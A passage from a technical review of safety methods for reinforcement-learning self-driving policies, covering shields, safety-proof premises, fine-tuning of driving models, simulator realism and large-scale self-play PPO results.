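| Neither | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
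| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The lane check improved success at two of the three junctions, probably because the policy had fewer bad actions to explore. The junction check reduced success at all three. Only the two checks together eliminated collisions, because each covers dangers that the other does not.

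The junction check is so restrictive partly because it does not use traffic lights or signs. A car with priority still waits for any vehicle that could enter its path. At a fourth junction, the car with the layer mostly stood still, and the researchers left that junction out of the results. Some of the failures may be delays, because a drive ends when its time runs out, even if the car is waiting for a gap.

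The criticism that these layers make the car too cautious is well supported for junctions but much weaker for motorways. On a motorway, most nearby vehicles travel in the same direction as the car, and it can usually keep a safe distance. At a junction, a layer that assumes the worst of every approaching driver leaves the car very few gaps to enter. Adding right-of-way rules would shrink the areas those drivers are predicted to occupy, but the proof would then depend on them obeying the rules.

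### Testing the premises

Simulated tests can reveal programming errors in a layer, but they are a poor test of the premises of its safety proof. Several premises hold automatically because the simulator provides exact positions and moves the car according to the equations it was given. Wang's recorded test set also contained only about 900 drives, so even zero collisions is compatible with a collision rate of about one in 300 drives, and the case for a lower rate depends on the proof.

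#### The model covers the real vehicle

The model may be simpler than reality, but it must include everything the real vehicle could do. The safe-distance formula in the lane-change study assumes that both vehicles can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared and that the car behind reacts within 0.32 seconds. When both travel at 30 metres per second, the required gap is only 9.6 metres. As with the RSS distance, this gap is too short if the car behind brakes less hard than assumed. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 11.5, it hits the leader with a speed difference of about 9 metres per second.

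Engineers can compare a model with recordings to check that its predicted sets contain every observed movement. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this check and note that overly wide bounds restrict the car, while overly narrow ones make it unsafe. A single movement outside the sets proves the model wrong, but even if every recorded movement falls inside them, a later one could still exceed the bounds, for example on ice.

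#### Perception errors stay within bounds

A layer can allow for a known measurement error by enlarging the area around each vehicle. Suppose the car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 30 metres per second when it is really 29, and both brake at 8 metres per second squared. The calculated safe distance is then 3.7 metres too short, and adding 3.7 metres to the required gap corrects for the error.

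A vehicle that the sensors miss completely is a much worse problem, because the layer has no area to enlarge. The urban study assumed exact detection and no hidden vehicles, and it excluded pedestrians and cyclists, so its results are little evidence of how the layer would handle a child stepping out from behind a parked van. To cover that case, the layer would have to assume that someone might emerge from every hidden area, which would slow the car considerably.

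#### Other drivers behave as assumed

The proof no longer applies if another driver exceeds the assumed acceleration or breaks a rule that the model relies on. For example, an illegal cut-in can leave the car without a safe distance. The car may still avoid a crash, but this is not guaranteed. Wang handles these situations by relaxing the constraints, and acknowledges that the sideways motion assumed for an illegally merging vehicle is not a formally correct worst case. This is acceptable under legal safety because a resulting crash would be the other driver's fault.

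#### The check finishes in time

In the lane-change study, the average training step took 5.46 seconds with the layer and 0.112 seconds without it, about 49 times as long. Total training time rose only 16-fold, because PPO needed about a third as many steps with the layer. Most of the extra time goes to generating and checking every possible path. The researchers wanted a faster implementation before using the layer in a real vehicle.

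The urban layer starts its check at least 0.04 seconds before the current plan ends. Training took about 0.17 seconds per step, but this includes the simulation and learning, so the time for the check alone is unknown. A late result does not have to cause a crash, because the car can carry out its stored fallback. But if results are often late, the car will keep braking unnecessarily.

#### A fallback exists from the start

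The induction must start from a state that has a verified action. Krasowski and colleagues excluded urban scenarios that began outside the invariably safe set and those in which a vehicle appeared close to the car during the first planning cycle. A car on the road could start inside the set by switching the layer on only once it has enough space, but it cannot prevent a vehicle from appearing out of a driveway.

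The fallback must also work when the car needs it. The urban layer's fallback planner was designed for comfort and has a limited ability to react sharply. That ability matters most when another driver has just broken a rule. The researchers suggest a more capable emergency planner, but deciding when to activate it is a separate problem.

### Learning the model from data

Several studies from 2026 try to relax the first premise by learning how the environment behaves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to estimate a range for each transition probability. The shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those ranges. If all the ranges are correct, which holds with 95 percent confidence, the probability of breaking the safety rule stays below the chosen limit.

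This approach requires a large number of samples. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions, and one of them is a collision that never occurred in 1,000 tries. For 95 percent confidence in all the transitions together, the shield must allow for a collision probability of up to about 1 percent. After 20,000 tries without a collision, it must still allow for up to 0.05 percent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with PPO on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. With few samples, the shielded program earned less reward, and in some cases the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. A shield based on single estimates often earned more but frequently broke the limit when data were scarce. The tests were small, with 15 evaluation runs and three random seeds, and the samples came from a simulator. If a driving shield were built this way, any errors in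 how the simulator models human drivers would carry over to the shield, and the 95 percent confidence would not account for them.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn a weaker form of invariant set. From any state in the set, some policy can keep the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If N covers 10 seconds of driving and ε is 0.001, the bound still allows about a 30 percent chance of leaving the set within an hour, so a useful guarantee for a car would need a much smaller ε.

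The method also replaces one assumption with others. The designer must supply an initial safe set and a list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify such a list for traffic. The proof applies to a fixed set and requires independent data for each stage of the calculation, but in practice the program reuses data while it repeatedly enlarges the set. Hashimoto and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover these updates without a further argument.

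*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* describes a method that starts with rules for estimating whether a single action is safe, then learns the probability that a whole manoeuvre will be safe. The method does not use a transition model or provide a hard guarantee.

On the larger of its two simplified road maps, learning these probabilities alongside the policy led to 87 percent fewer safety violations than unshielded PPO over the same manoeuvres, and 83 percent fewer than a Lagrangian version. Learning them beforehand brought violations close to zero. But the shield only makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely, and the tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

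## Can safety be added to a driving model that is already trained?

Many current driving models start by imitating human drivers rather than by trial and error. A neural network receives camera images from recorded human drives and learns to output the path that the driver took. Researchers then correct the trained model through further training, called fine-tuning. But the same weights produce the model's behaviour in every situation, so training it to avoid one kind of crash can make it worse at something it already did well.

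Training a driving model to imitate humans leaves plenty of errors to correct. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency stop. A path that ends slightly ahead of the human driver's has the same training error as one that ends slightly behind it, although only the path that goes too far can hit the vehicle in front. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that errors also build up, because a copied policy makes further mistakes once it reaches states that the human driver never visited.

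### Penalising collisions in recorded scenes

Shang and colleagues' model chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths, each four seconds long. They fine-tune it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For each recorded scene, the program samples 1,024 paths and gives each a driving score:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

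Every term lies between 0 and 1, so a zero for collisions makes the whole score zero. The preferred path has the best combination of driving score and similarity to the human's path. The rejected path is the most human-like one among those that score below 0.3, because imitation is least able to rule out a dangerous path that looks human. Training then lowers

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(a_w) / π_ref(a_w) ) − log( π(a_l) / π_ref(a_l) ) ] )

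where a_w is the preferred path, a_l is the rejected one, π_ref is a fixed reference model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 if the model matches the reference. If the preferred path becomes twice as probable and the rejected one a quarter as probable, it falls to 0.59.

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same driving score as a reward. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs written reasoning and a path. The model samples several outputs for the same scene, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an invented example, four paths that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 have advantages of about +0.7, +0.7, +0.4 and −1.7. This algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), resembles PPO but needs no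 value function.

Fine-tuning with DriveDPO or AutoVLA can change the car's choice in any situation, but neither method guarantees that a particular choice will be safe. On NAVSIM, a test built from recorded drives, fine-tuning raised the average driving score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100 for DriveDPO and from 80.5 to 89.1 for AutoVLA. The no-collision part of the score rose from 97.9 to 98.5 for DriveDPO and from 96.9 to 98.4 for AutoVLA. However, both methods trained the model on the same score that the test uses. NAVSIM also scores only a few seconds of planned driving, and the other vehicles do not react to the car.

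Closed-loop results could differ, since *LaWanle* cites evidence that open-loop and closed-loop scores rank driving models differently. Neither study shows that its fine-tuning helps in closed loop. Shang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short drives in CARLA, each with one dangerous situation. It succeeded on 30.6 percent, against 30.0 percent for the best of the older models in their comparison, a difference of one or two drives. They did not test the version without DPO on Bench2Drive. AutoVLA succeeded on 57.7 percent, but Zhou and colleagues describe that version as trained only by supervised learning, although *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a reinforcement learning result.

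### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their own vision-language-action model with PPO while it drove in CARLA. The model picks a speed command and a path command, and a second part of the network turns them into a path. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination. Colliding, running a red light, missing a stop sign or leaving the route gives −1 and ends the drive.

This penalty for a collision is quite small. Suppose a car either crashes, with probability p, or reaches its destination. Its expected reward is 1 − 2p, ignoring discounting, while a car that waits forever earns 0. A manoeuvre with a 40 percent risk of a crash therefore earns more on average than waiting forever. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a similar reward, but replaces arrival with the share of the route completed.

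With all four penalties, success on Bench2Drive rose from 49.3 to 55.1 percent, or about 13 more drives out of 220. Penalising only collisions raised it to 50.7 percent but lowered the success rate for merging from 30.3 to 28.0 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that the car had learned to avoid collisions more proactively, which suited overtaking but not merging.

The gain disappeared when Fu and colleagues removed a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Plain PPO reduced the success rate to 46.7 percent, below its level before fine-tuning. Even with the term, too many passes of training reduced it to 45.1 percent. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, which Saunders and colleagues also found in Pong.

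PPO's clipping does not prevent forgetting, because it compares each policy only with the one from the previous round. An action whose probability rises by 20 percent in every round is about six times as likely after ten rounds. Fu and colleagues added a term that measures the KL divergence from the imitation-trained model, which stays fixed throughout training. DriveDPO and AutoVLA include similar terms. These terms discourage change but do not rule it out, and they cover only situations that come up in training. Fu and colleagues trained on 44 routes, so a skill that none of those routes requires has little protection.

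*CRAFT* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained driving models in closed loop and likewise found that PPO improved some abilities but not others. *CRAFT* promotes a different algorithm, which gave more consistent gains.

### Freezing the original model

Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition. *AXE* (2026) freezes a planner with 48.3 million parameters and uses PPO to train 0.54 million new ones inside it. The new parameters affect the planner's output in every state, so its behaviour can change anywhere, even though the addition is small. The addition also may not fix existing flaws. For example, the planner can drive through a red light because its training labels leave out the state of the traffic lights.

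*VITAL* (2026) instead adds a correction to the path that the frozen model outputs. The correction has a maximum size and starts at zero, so the car at first drives exactly as before. *VITAL* states that these properties do not guarantee that each correction is safe.

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, also train a limited correction, using PPO in CARLA. On 36 long and difficult routes, success rose from zero to 25 percent, a large improvement for a model that had failed every route. On Bench2Drive, overall success was 68.2 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for SimLingo, the imitation-trained model on which they based theirs. Success on individual skills changed much more:

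| Skill | SimLingo | With PPO correction |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 68.6% |

Both columns use the same language model, though Shi and colleagues may have trained their starting model slightly differently from SimLingo. The car seems to have become much worse at obeying traffic signs even though the original weights were frozen and the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs. The correction is active at every step, so it can override the original model even when that model was right.

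*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its planned path during the drive. On 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the cars drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31 percent. Safety and progress are still hard to balance. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the term for progress reduced collisions from 10 to 2 but also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15.

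### Correcting only the states where the model would fail

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, freeze the original model and limit the correction to certain states. Their method, recoverability policy editing (RPE), depends on two sets:

- The feasible set contains every state from which the original model would stay safe forever. Here "safe" means that the car neither collides nor leaves the drivable area.
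- The recoverable set contains states outside the feasible set from which some correction can bring the car back to it without an accident on the way.

In theory, the program finds the feasible set by starting with all states that are safe now. It removes any state from which the original model's action leads outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. This is similar to computing a shield by model checking, except that it considers only the action the original model would take.

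To find the recoverable set, the program calculates a recovery value G for each state. G is 1 in the feasible set and 0 after an accident. Everywhere else it is

G(s) = β × (the highest G(s′) that any action can reach)

where s′ is the next state and β is slightly below 1. A state from which the car needs at least T steps to recover has a value of β^T. With β = 0.99, the value is 0.90 ten steps away and 0.37 a hundred steps away. If recovery is impossible, it is 0.

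The executed action is then

a_exec = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s)

where π is the frozen model, δ is the correction and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate opens when the car is outside the feasible set but can recover, and closes once the car is back inside. While it is closed, the car does exactly what the original model proposes.

PPO trains only the correction. The reward is 1 for returning to the feasible set and 0 otherwise, and each practice run ends with a return or an accident. The reward leaves out speed and comfort because the original model takes over again after the recovery. PPO assumes that its training data come from the policy being trained, and this holds because every sample comes from a step when the gate is open and the car carries out that policy's correction.

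Guan and Li first demonstrate the method on a simplified highway with an on-ramp and a construction zone. The car's forward speed is constant, and the policy controls only its sideways speed. The original policy steers towards the lane's centreline when the car is near it and away from it everywhere else. Its feasible set therefore shrinks during the calculation to a strip around the centreline. As PPO trains the correction, the recoverable set grows from that strip to its largest possible size.

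Some states on the on-ramp stay outside both sets. Another policy could keep the car safe there, but no correction can bring the car back to the strip where the original policy works. The gate does not open in those states, and the original policy keeps driving towards an avoidable accident.

### Results on 1,708 city scenarios

Guan and Li then tested RPE in closed-loop simulation on 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan recordings. The original model collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction changes the planned path at four points up to two seconds ahead and fades out before three seconds.

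In one scenario, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original model slows down for the light and collides after 14.1 seconds. With RPE, the gate opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. The corrections speed the car up and move it to the left, and it passes the other vehicle with 0.53 metres to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. A layer that could only brake could not have made these corrections. However, the other vehicle followed its recorded path and could not react. Guan and Li also do not report whether the car then stopped for the light.

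RPE prevented the accident in 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, which is the 48 percent reduction in safety incidents that Guan and Li report. That figure leaves out 13 scenarios that were safe with the original model but became unsafe with RPE. Including those, accidents fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43 percent.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained all the model's weights on the same unsafe scenarios. It repaired almost as many of these, 45.5 percent, but caused accidents in 593 of the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe. The number of unsafe scenarios nearly tripled, from 244 before safety training to about 726. The retrained car also drove more efficiently, but it was less comfortable and followed traffic laws less closely.

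This shows how badly retraining can go, but the baseline was easy to beat. Guan and Li name several common ways to preserve skills, such as penalizing departures from the original model, but do not describe using any of them in the baseline. They also did not compare RPE with DriveDPO, AutoVLA or an intervention layer that brakes.

Driving performance appears to suffer little, but Guan and Li give driving scores only for the scenarios that were already safe. In those, the average scores for risk, comfort, efficiency and compliance all changed by less than half a point out of 100. The gate was open only 1.2 percent of the time in these scenarios, so the averages could hardly have changed. In the originally unsafe scenarios, it was open 39 percent of the time.

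The methods differ in where they can change the car's behaviour and in how far closed-loop tests support them:

| Method | Original weights | Where the action can change | Closed-loop result, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues (DriveDPO) | Retrained | Every state | No "before" result |
| Zhou and colleagues (AutoVLA) | Frozen, with trained additions inside | Every state | No "after" result |
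| Fu and colleagues (MindDrive) | Mostly frozen, with trained additions inside | Every state | Success 49.3% → 55.1% |
| Shi and colleagues (CLEAR) | Frozen | Every state | Success 67.3% → 68.2% |
| Guan and Li, retraining baseline | Retrained | Every state | Accidents 244 → 726 |
| Guan and Li (RPE) | Frozen | States that the gate selects | Accidents 244 → 140 |

The success rates come from Bench2Drive and the accident counts from nuPlan, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. RPE is the only one of the six methods with a safety theorem.

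### The theorem and the system that was tested

The theorem states that the car never has an accident if it starts in the feasible set and every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that the present state and the car's action completely determine the next state. Other drivers' behaviour must therefore also follow from the state, and any deviation from that behaviour counts as a disturbance.

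Part of this guarantee is true by definition, because a disturbance counts as "recoverable" only if a correction can still save the car afterward. The theorem does not bound how often unrecoverable disturbances occur in traffic. The more substantial part of the guarantee is that the procedure finds the largest possible set of recoverable states and the fastest way back from each one.

The tested system only approximates those sets. One network estimates whether a state is feasible, and another estimates its recovery value. The gate opens when the first estimate is below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and closes when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from switching back and forth at the boundary.

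Both estimates can be wrong. To train the feasibility network, Guan and Li label every state in an accident-free drive as feasible, even if the car would have crashed a second after the recording ended. If a drive ends in an accident, they label all the states before it as infeasible, including early ones from which the car might usually have stayed safe. The recovery threshold is also ambiguous. In the theory, any value above zero means the car can certainly recover. But a network's estimate of 0.1 could mean either a certain recovery about 230 steps away or a quick one that works about one time in ten.

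The published percentages make it possible to work out where the system failed. They imply that the gate opened in 202 of the unsafe scenarios and 85 of the safe ones. If the simulation repeats exactly whenever the gate stays closed, the outcomes were as follows:

| | Originally unsafe | Originally safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gate never opened | 42 | 1,379 |
| Gate opened, no accident | 117 | 72 |
| Gate opened, accident | 85 | 13 |

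The 42 accidents in the first row may be compatible with the theorem, because some of those cars may have been beyond recovery. In other cases, the feasibility network may have failed to detect the danger. The 85 accidents after the gate had opened are harder to justify, because the system had classified each of those cars as recoverable. Either the classification was wrong, the correction was not good enough, or a further disturbance followed.

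The 13 new accidents show most clearly that the system falls short of the theorem. With exact sets and the best possible correction, opening the gate could not cause an accident unless a later disturbance made recovery impossible. In the test, about 15 percent of the safe scenarios in which the gate opened ended in an accident. RPE did little harm overall mainly because its gate rarely opened when the original model was driving safely.

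Raising the recovery threshold would probably prevent some of these accidents, but the gate would stay closed in more of the scenarios it now repairs. A closed gate also leaves the original model in control when the car is beyond recovery, even if hard braking could still soften the impact. A car with RPE would therefore need a separate emergency fallback.

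## What do comparisons in driving simulators show?

In Guan and Li's red-light scenario, the vehicle coming from the side followed its recorded path and could not brake. If it had been able to react, the original model might not have crashed. A collision rate therefore depends on how the self-driving car drives, but also on how the simulator moves the other vehicles and which crashes it counts.

### What each simulator tests

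| Simulator | What the car drives in | How the other vehicles move |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Road networks of any size, with simple vehicle motion | Rules for following and changing lanes |
| highway-env | Small motorway, merging and junction tasks | Rules |
| CommonRoad | A library of planning scenarios from the Technical University of Munich, many of them recorded | Mostly replay |
| MetaDrive | Randomly generated maps or imported recordings | Rules or replay |
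| CARLA | Three-dimensional towns with simulated cameras and vehicle physics | Rules, plus staged hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out |
| nuPlan | Excerpts of about 15 seconds from recorded city driving | Replay, or rules along the lane centre |
| Waymax and GPUDrive | Excerpts of about 9 seconds from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Replay, rules along the recorded path, or a learned policy |

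*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between speed and realism in driving simulators. Fast simulators usually give the policy exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, so they test its decisions but not its perception.

Test length also matters, because a nine-second excerpt can't reveal a mistake that leads to a crash twenty seconds later. CARLA routes are longer. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each route is 1 to 2 kilometres long, with 5 to 21 staged hazards and traffic driving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

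In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested one policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax and pointed out that the three define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle. The nuPlan score has no penalty for running red lights but deducts points for hard braking, so a layer that stops the car at a red light could lower its score. CARLA also counts a collision against the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind, whereas the Munich studies excluded collisions that other vehicles caused.

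### The intelligent driver model

Many simulators move the other cars with the intelligent driver model (IDM), the formula that Ye and colleagues adapted for their low-level controller. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000:

acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s* consists of a minimum gap s₀, a distance for the preferred time headway T, and an extra distance when the car is closing in. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate.

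Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and its desired speed is 30. With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1.5 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the car holds its speed when it is 55 metres behind a leader travelling at the same speed. If another vehicle pulls in 20 metres ahead, also at that speed, the car brakes under the formula at about 5 metres per second squared.

In its basic form, the formula has no reaction time, and the driver it models never looks away. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in 8 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 6 metres per second faster. If the driver behind brakes at once, a deceleration of 2.25 metres per second squared is enough to prevent a collision. A driver who takes a second to react has only 2 metres left and needs to brake at 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The simulator records a lane change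 without a collision where a human driver might well have hit the ego vehicle.

Simulated traffic controlled by a formula makes a safety module look more effective than it is. If the module fails to stop a dangerous lane change, the other driver may still prevent a collision. Hard braking also looks like a better fallback than it is, because the vehicle behind always responds immediately. A module has a further advantage if it predicts other cars with the same formula that controls them, as in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

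Less polite traffic can change the result completely, as the forced cut-ins did in Yan and colleagues' CARLA tests.

Traffic that follows the IDM isn't always easier than real traffic, though. The IDM controls only speed, so a Waymax vehicle that follows a recorded path can steer into a car that wasn't there in the recording. Jaeger and colleagues also replayed the human driver's own path through 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The replay's collision score, where 100 is best, was 98.8 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 85.6 when the IDM controlled them. Part of the drop occurred because the replayed driver could not adapt to vehicles that moved differently, but the drop also shows that the IDM vehicles often failed to behave like the drivers they replaced.

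### Several methods on one driving task

The most useful comparison would run plain PPO, PPO with a penalty, PPO-Lagrangian, constrained policy optimization and a shield on the same task, and report crashes, successes and interventions for each. Shperberg and colleagues came closest with their highway-env tasks, but they reported collisions mainly as curves. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared five constrained algorithms on recorded traffic but did not include a shield.

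Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, give more complete figures, though for SAC instead of PPO. Their hardest SUMO task is a long route through junctions without signals, a roundabout and a junction with traffic lights, followed by a motorway entry. They trained five methods on it for 2,000 drives each:

- SAC, with collisions and red-light violations subtracted from the reward.
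- SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier for safety costs.
- SMBPO, which learns a model of the traffic and penalises paths that the model predicts will be unsafe.
- FNI-RL, another model-based method, designed to encourage defensive driving.
- GTR2L, their own method. Several networks predict the next state and its safety cost, taking into account how other vehicles will respond to the car. A multiplier then penalises actions with a high predicted cost or an uncertain prediction.

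| Method | Training collisions | Test collisions | Test success | Intervention rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 556 | 24% | 72% | No layer | 5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 454 | 17% | 81% | No layer | 5 |
| SMBPO | 459 | 19% | 79% | None reported | 5 |
| FNI-RL | 340 | 12% | 88% | None reported | 5 |
| GTR2L | 284 | 5% | 95% | None reported | 5 |
| IDM with a fixed lane rule | No training | 32% | 46% | No layer | – |

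The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in the multiplier. The multiplier reduced training collisions by 18 percent and lowered the share of test drives with a collision from 24 to 17 percent, which is still about one drive in six.

GTR2L did best, though its result reflects the combined effect of several changes. During testing, it also adds random noise to any action its model rates as too risky, which makes it an unusual intervention layer. Hu and colleagues removed other parts of the method one at a time. Late in training, the collision rate was 6 percent for the full method, 9.5 percent without the safety boundary around other vehicles, and 11 percent without the reasoning about how those vehicles respond. They did not switch off the noise, so its contribution is unknown.

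Hu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7 percentage points for GTR2L's test collision rate and 10 for FNI-RL's. They calculated the rates over groups of ten drives, and chance alone would produce almost exactly these deviations, so we can infer little from them about how much the five training runs differed. The paper's text also gives GTR2L's collision rate as about 1 percent in two test tasks, but its results table lists 3 and 5 percent.

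On an easier task, an unprotected left turn in lighter traffic, the methods differed mainly during training. SAC had 167 collisions in 1,000 training drives, while the four safer methods had between 51 and 83. After training, SAC's collision rate was 1 percent, compared with 4 percent for SMBPO and FNI-RL and 2 percent for GTR2L. If the crashes happen only in a simulator, the main drawback of SAC's extra ones is the computing time they use.

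### PPO at very large scale

With enough training in simulation, PPO can reach low collision rates without any intervention layer. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system from Apple. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used it to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about a trillion steps, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

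The method is self-play, in which the policy practises against copies of itself. Li and colleagues note in their survey that most reinforcement learning studies of driving train only the ego vehicle and treat other road users as part of the environment. In GIGAFLOW, one network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world and trains on data from all of them. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the training gets harder without anyone designing new scenarios.

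Drivers in this traffic are far less considerate than those simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Each road user has its own reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. The policy isn't given the other drivers' weights, so it has to handle all of these behaviors.

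PPO also discards up to 80 percent of its samples, removing those with advantages close to zero. These come mostly from ordinary driving, where the chosen action makes little difference. The updates can then be based mainly on the rarer moments when an action is clearly better or worse than expected.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues followed the policy's progress at a bottleneck where several motorway lanes merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. All of them got through reliably only after 100 billion. PPO trained for a million steps in the takeover studies and 100,000 in Zhang and colleagues' CARLA experiments. Steps are not equivalent across simulators, but many published comparisons probably compared a safety module with a PPO driver that had barely begun to learn.

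Two other studies used less experience. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used self-play PPO in GPUDrive to train a small network, which took one day on a single graphics processor. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Jaeger and colleagues trained only the ego vehicle. Their reward was the share of the route completed at each step, reduced for lesser violations such as speeding. A collision ended the drive, so the car lost any further reward.

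| Study | Training experience | Test | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | About 1 trillion steps | 1,118 nuPlan scenarios | 15 (1.3%) |
| Same policy | Same | 44,097 Waymax scenarios | 187 (0.42%) |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 to 2 billion steps | 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes | 0.44% of vehicles per scene, on average |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 300 million steps | 36 CARLA routes | 0.36 per km with vehicles, 0.01 with pedestrians |
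| Jaeger and colleagues, trained again | 500 million steps | 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, IDM traffic | Collision score 97.1 out of 100 |

The CARLA rates use that benchmark's usual unit, collisions per kilometre. The rows describe different tests, so they do not rank the policies.

#### What the low rates leave out

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. They attribute all 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. Of the 187 in Waymax, they blame 104 on IDM vehicles and 78 on scenarios that began with a collision already under way. That leaves five that the policy could have avoided, or about one in 8,800 scenarios. They judged their own system, but they published videos of the collisions, so others can check their judgments.

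They also report that the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in GIGAFLOW itself, with less random disturbance than in training and with every road user set to prioritise safety. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. This comparison favours the policy, because human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or in a hurry, while the other simulated cars were all driven carefully by the same policy.

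The average collision rate of 0.44 percent in GPUDrive includes many vehicles that were already next to their goals. Excluding those vehicles, the collision rate was 0.5 percent, and another 0.6 percent of vehicles left the road. A rate of 0.5 percent per nine-second scene amounts to about one crash every 30 minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that this is far worse than human driving. About 9 percent of the scenes contained at least one vehicle that crashed, left the road or missed its goal. The tests had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

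In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues' PPO policy had far fewer vehicle collisions than Roach, an earlier PPO driver, which had 2.42 vehicle collisions per kilometre on the same routes. The rule-based driver PDM-Lite had 0.18 per kilometre, but it drove more slowly and had the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which type of hazard would appear. In nuPlan, another rule-based planner scored slightly higher for avoiding collisions than Jaeger and colleagues' policy, at 97.9 against 97.1.

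The effect of using more samples in each PPO update depends on the reward. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number from 256 to 1,024, the average driving score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes, the car had learned to stay still, which earned points for good position and direction. With their simpler reward, the score rose from 21 to 38.

#### Results from 2026

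*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to follow GIGAFLOW's large-scale self-play approach with the open library PufferDrive. The policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance, but the training also differed in major ways, so this was not an exact replication.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a PPO policy trained as the only learning driver with versions that also controlled up to ten other vehicles. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests, even with twice as many training updates.

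The variety of training scenes seems to matter a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the share of at-fault collisions in IDM traffic fell from 42.8 percent with 10 training maps to 5.8 percent with 1,000. It then levelled off, at 3.2 percent with 10,000 maps and 3.8 percent with 50,000, a difference within the margin of error.

### What does a safety module add when crashes are free?

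When all training takes place in a simulator, preventing crashes during training has no benefit in itself. The policy learns which actions to avoid from collisions, and a layer that blocks those actions removes that data. A safety module could still be worth using if it reduced the number of training steps, as the Munich group's reachable-set layer did.

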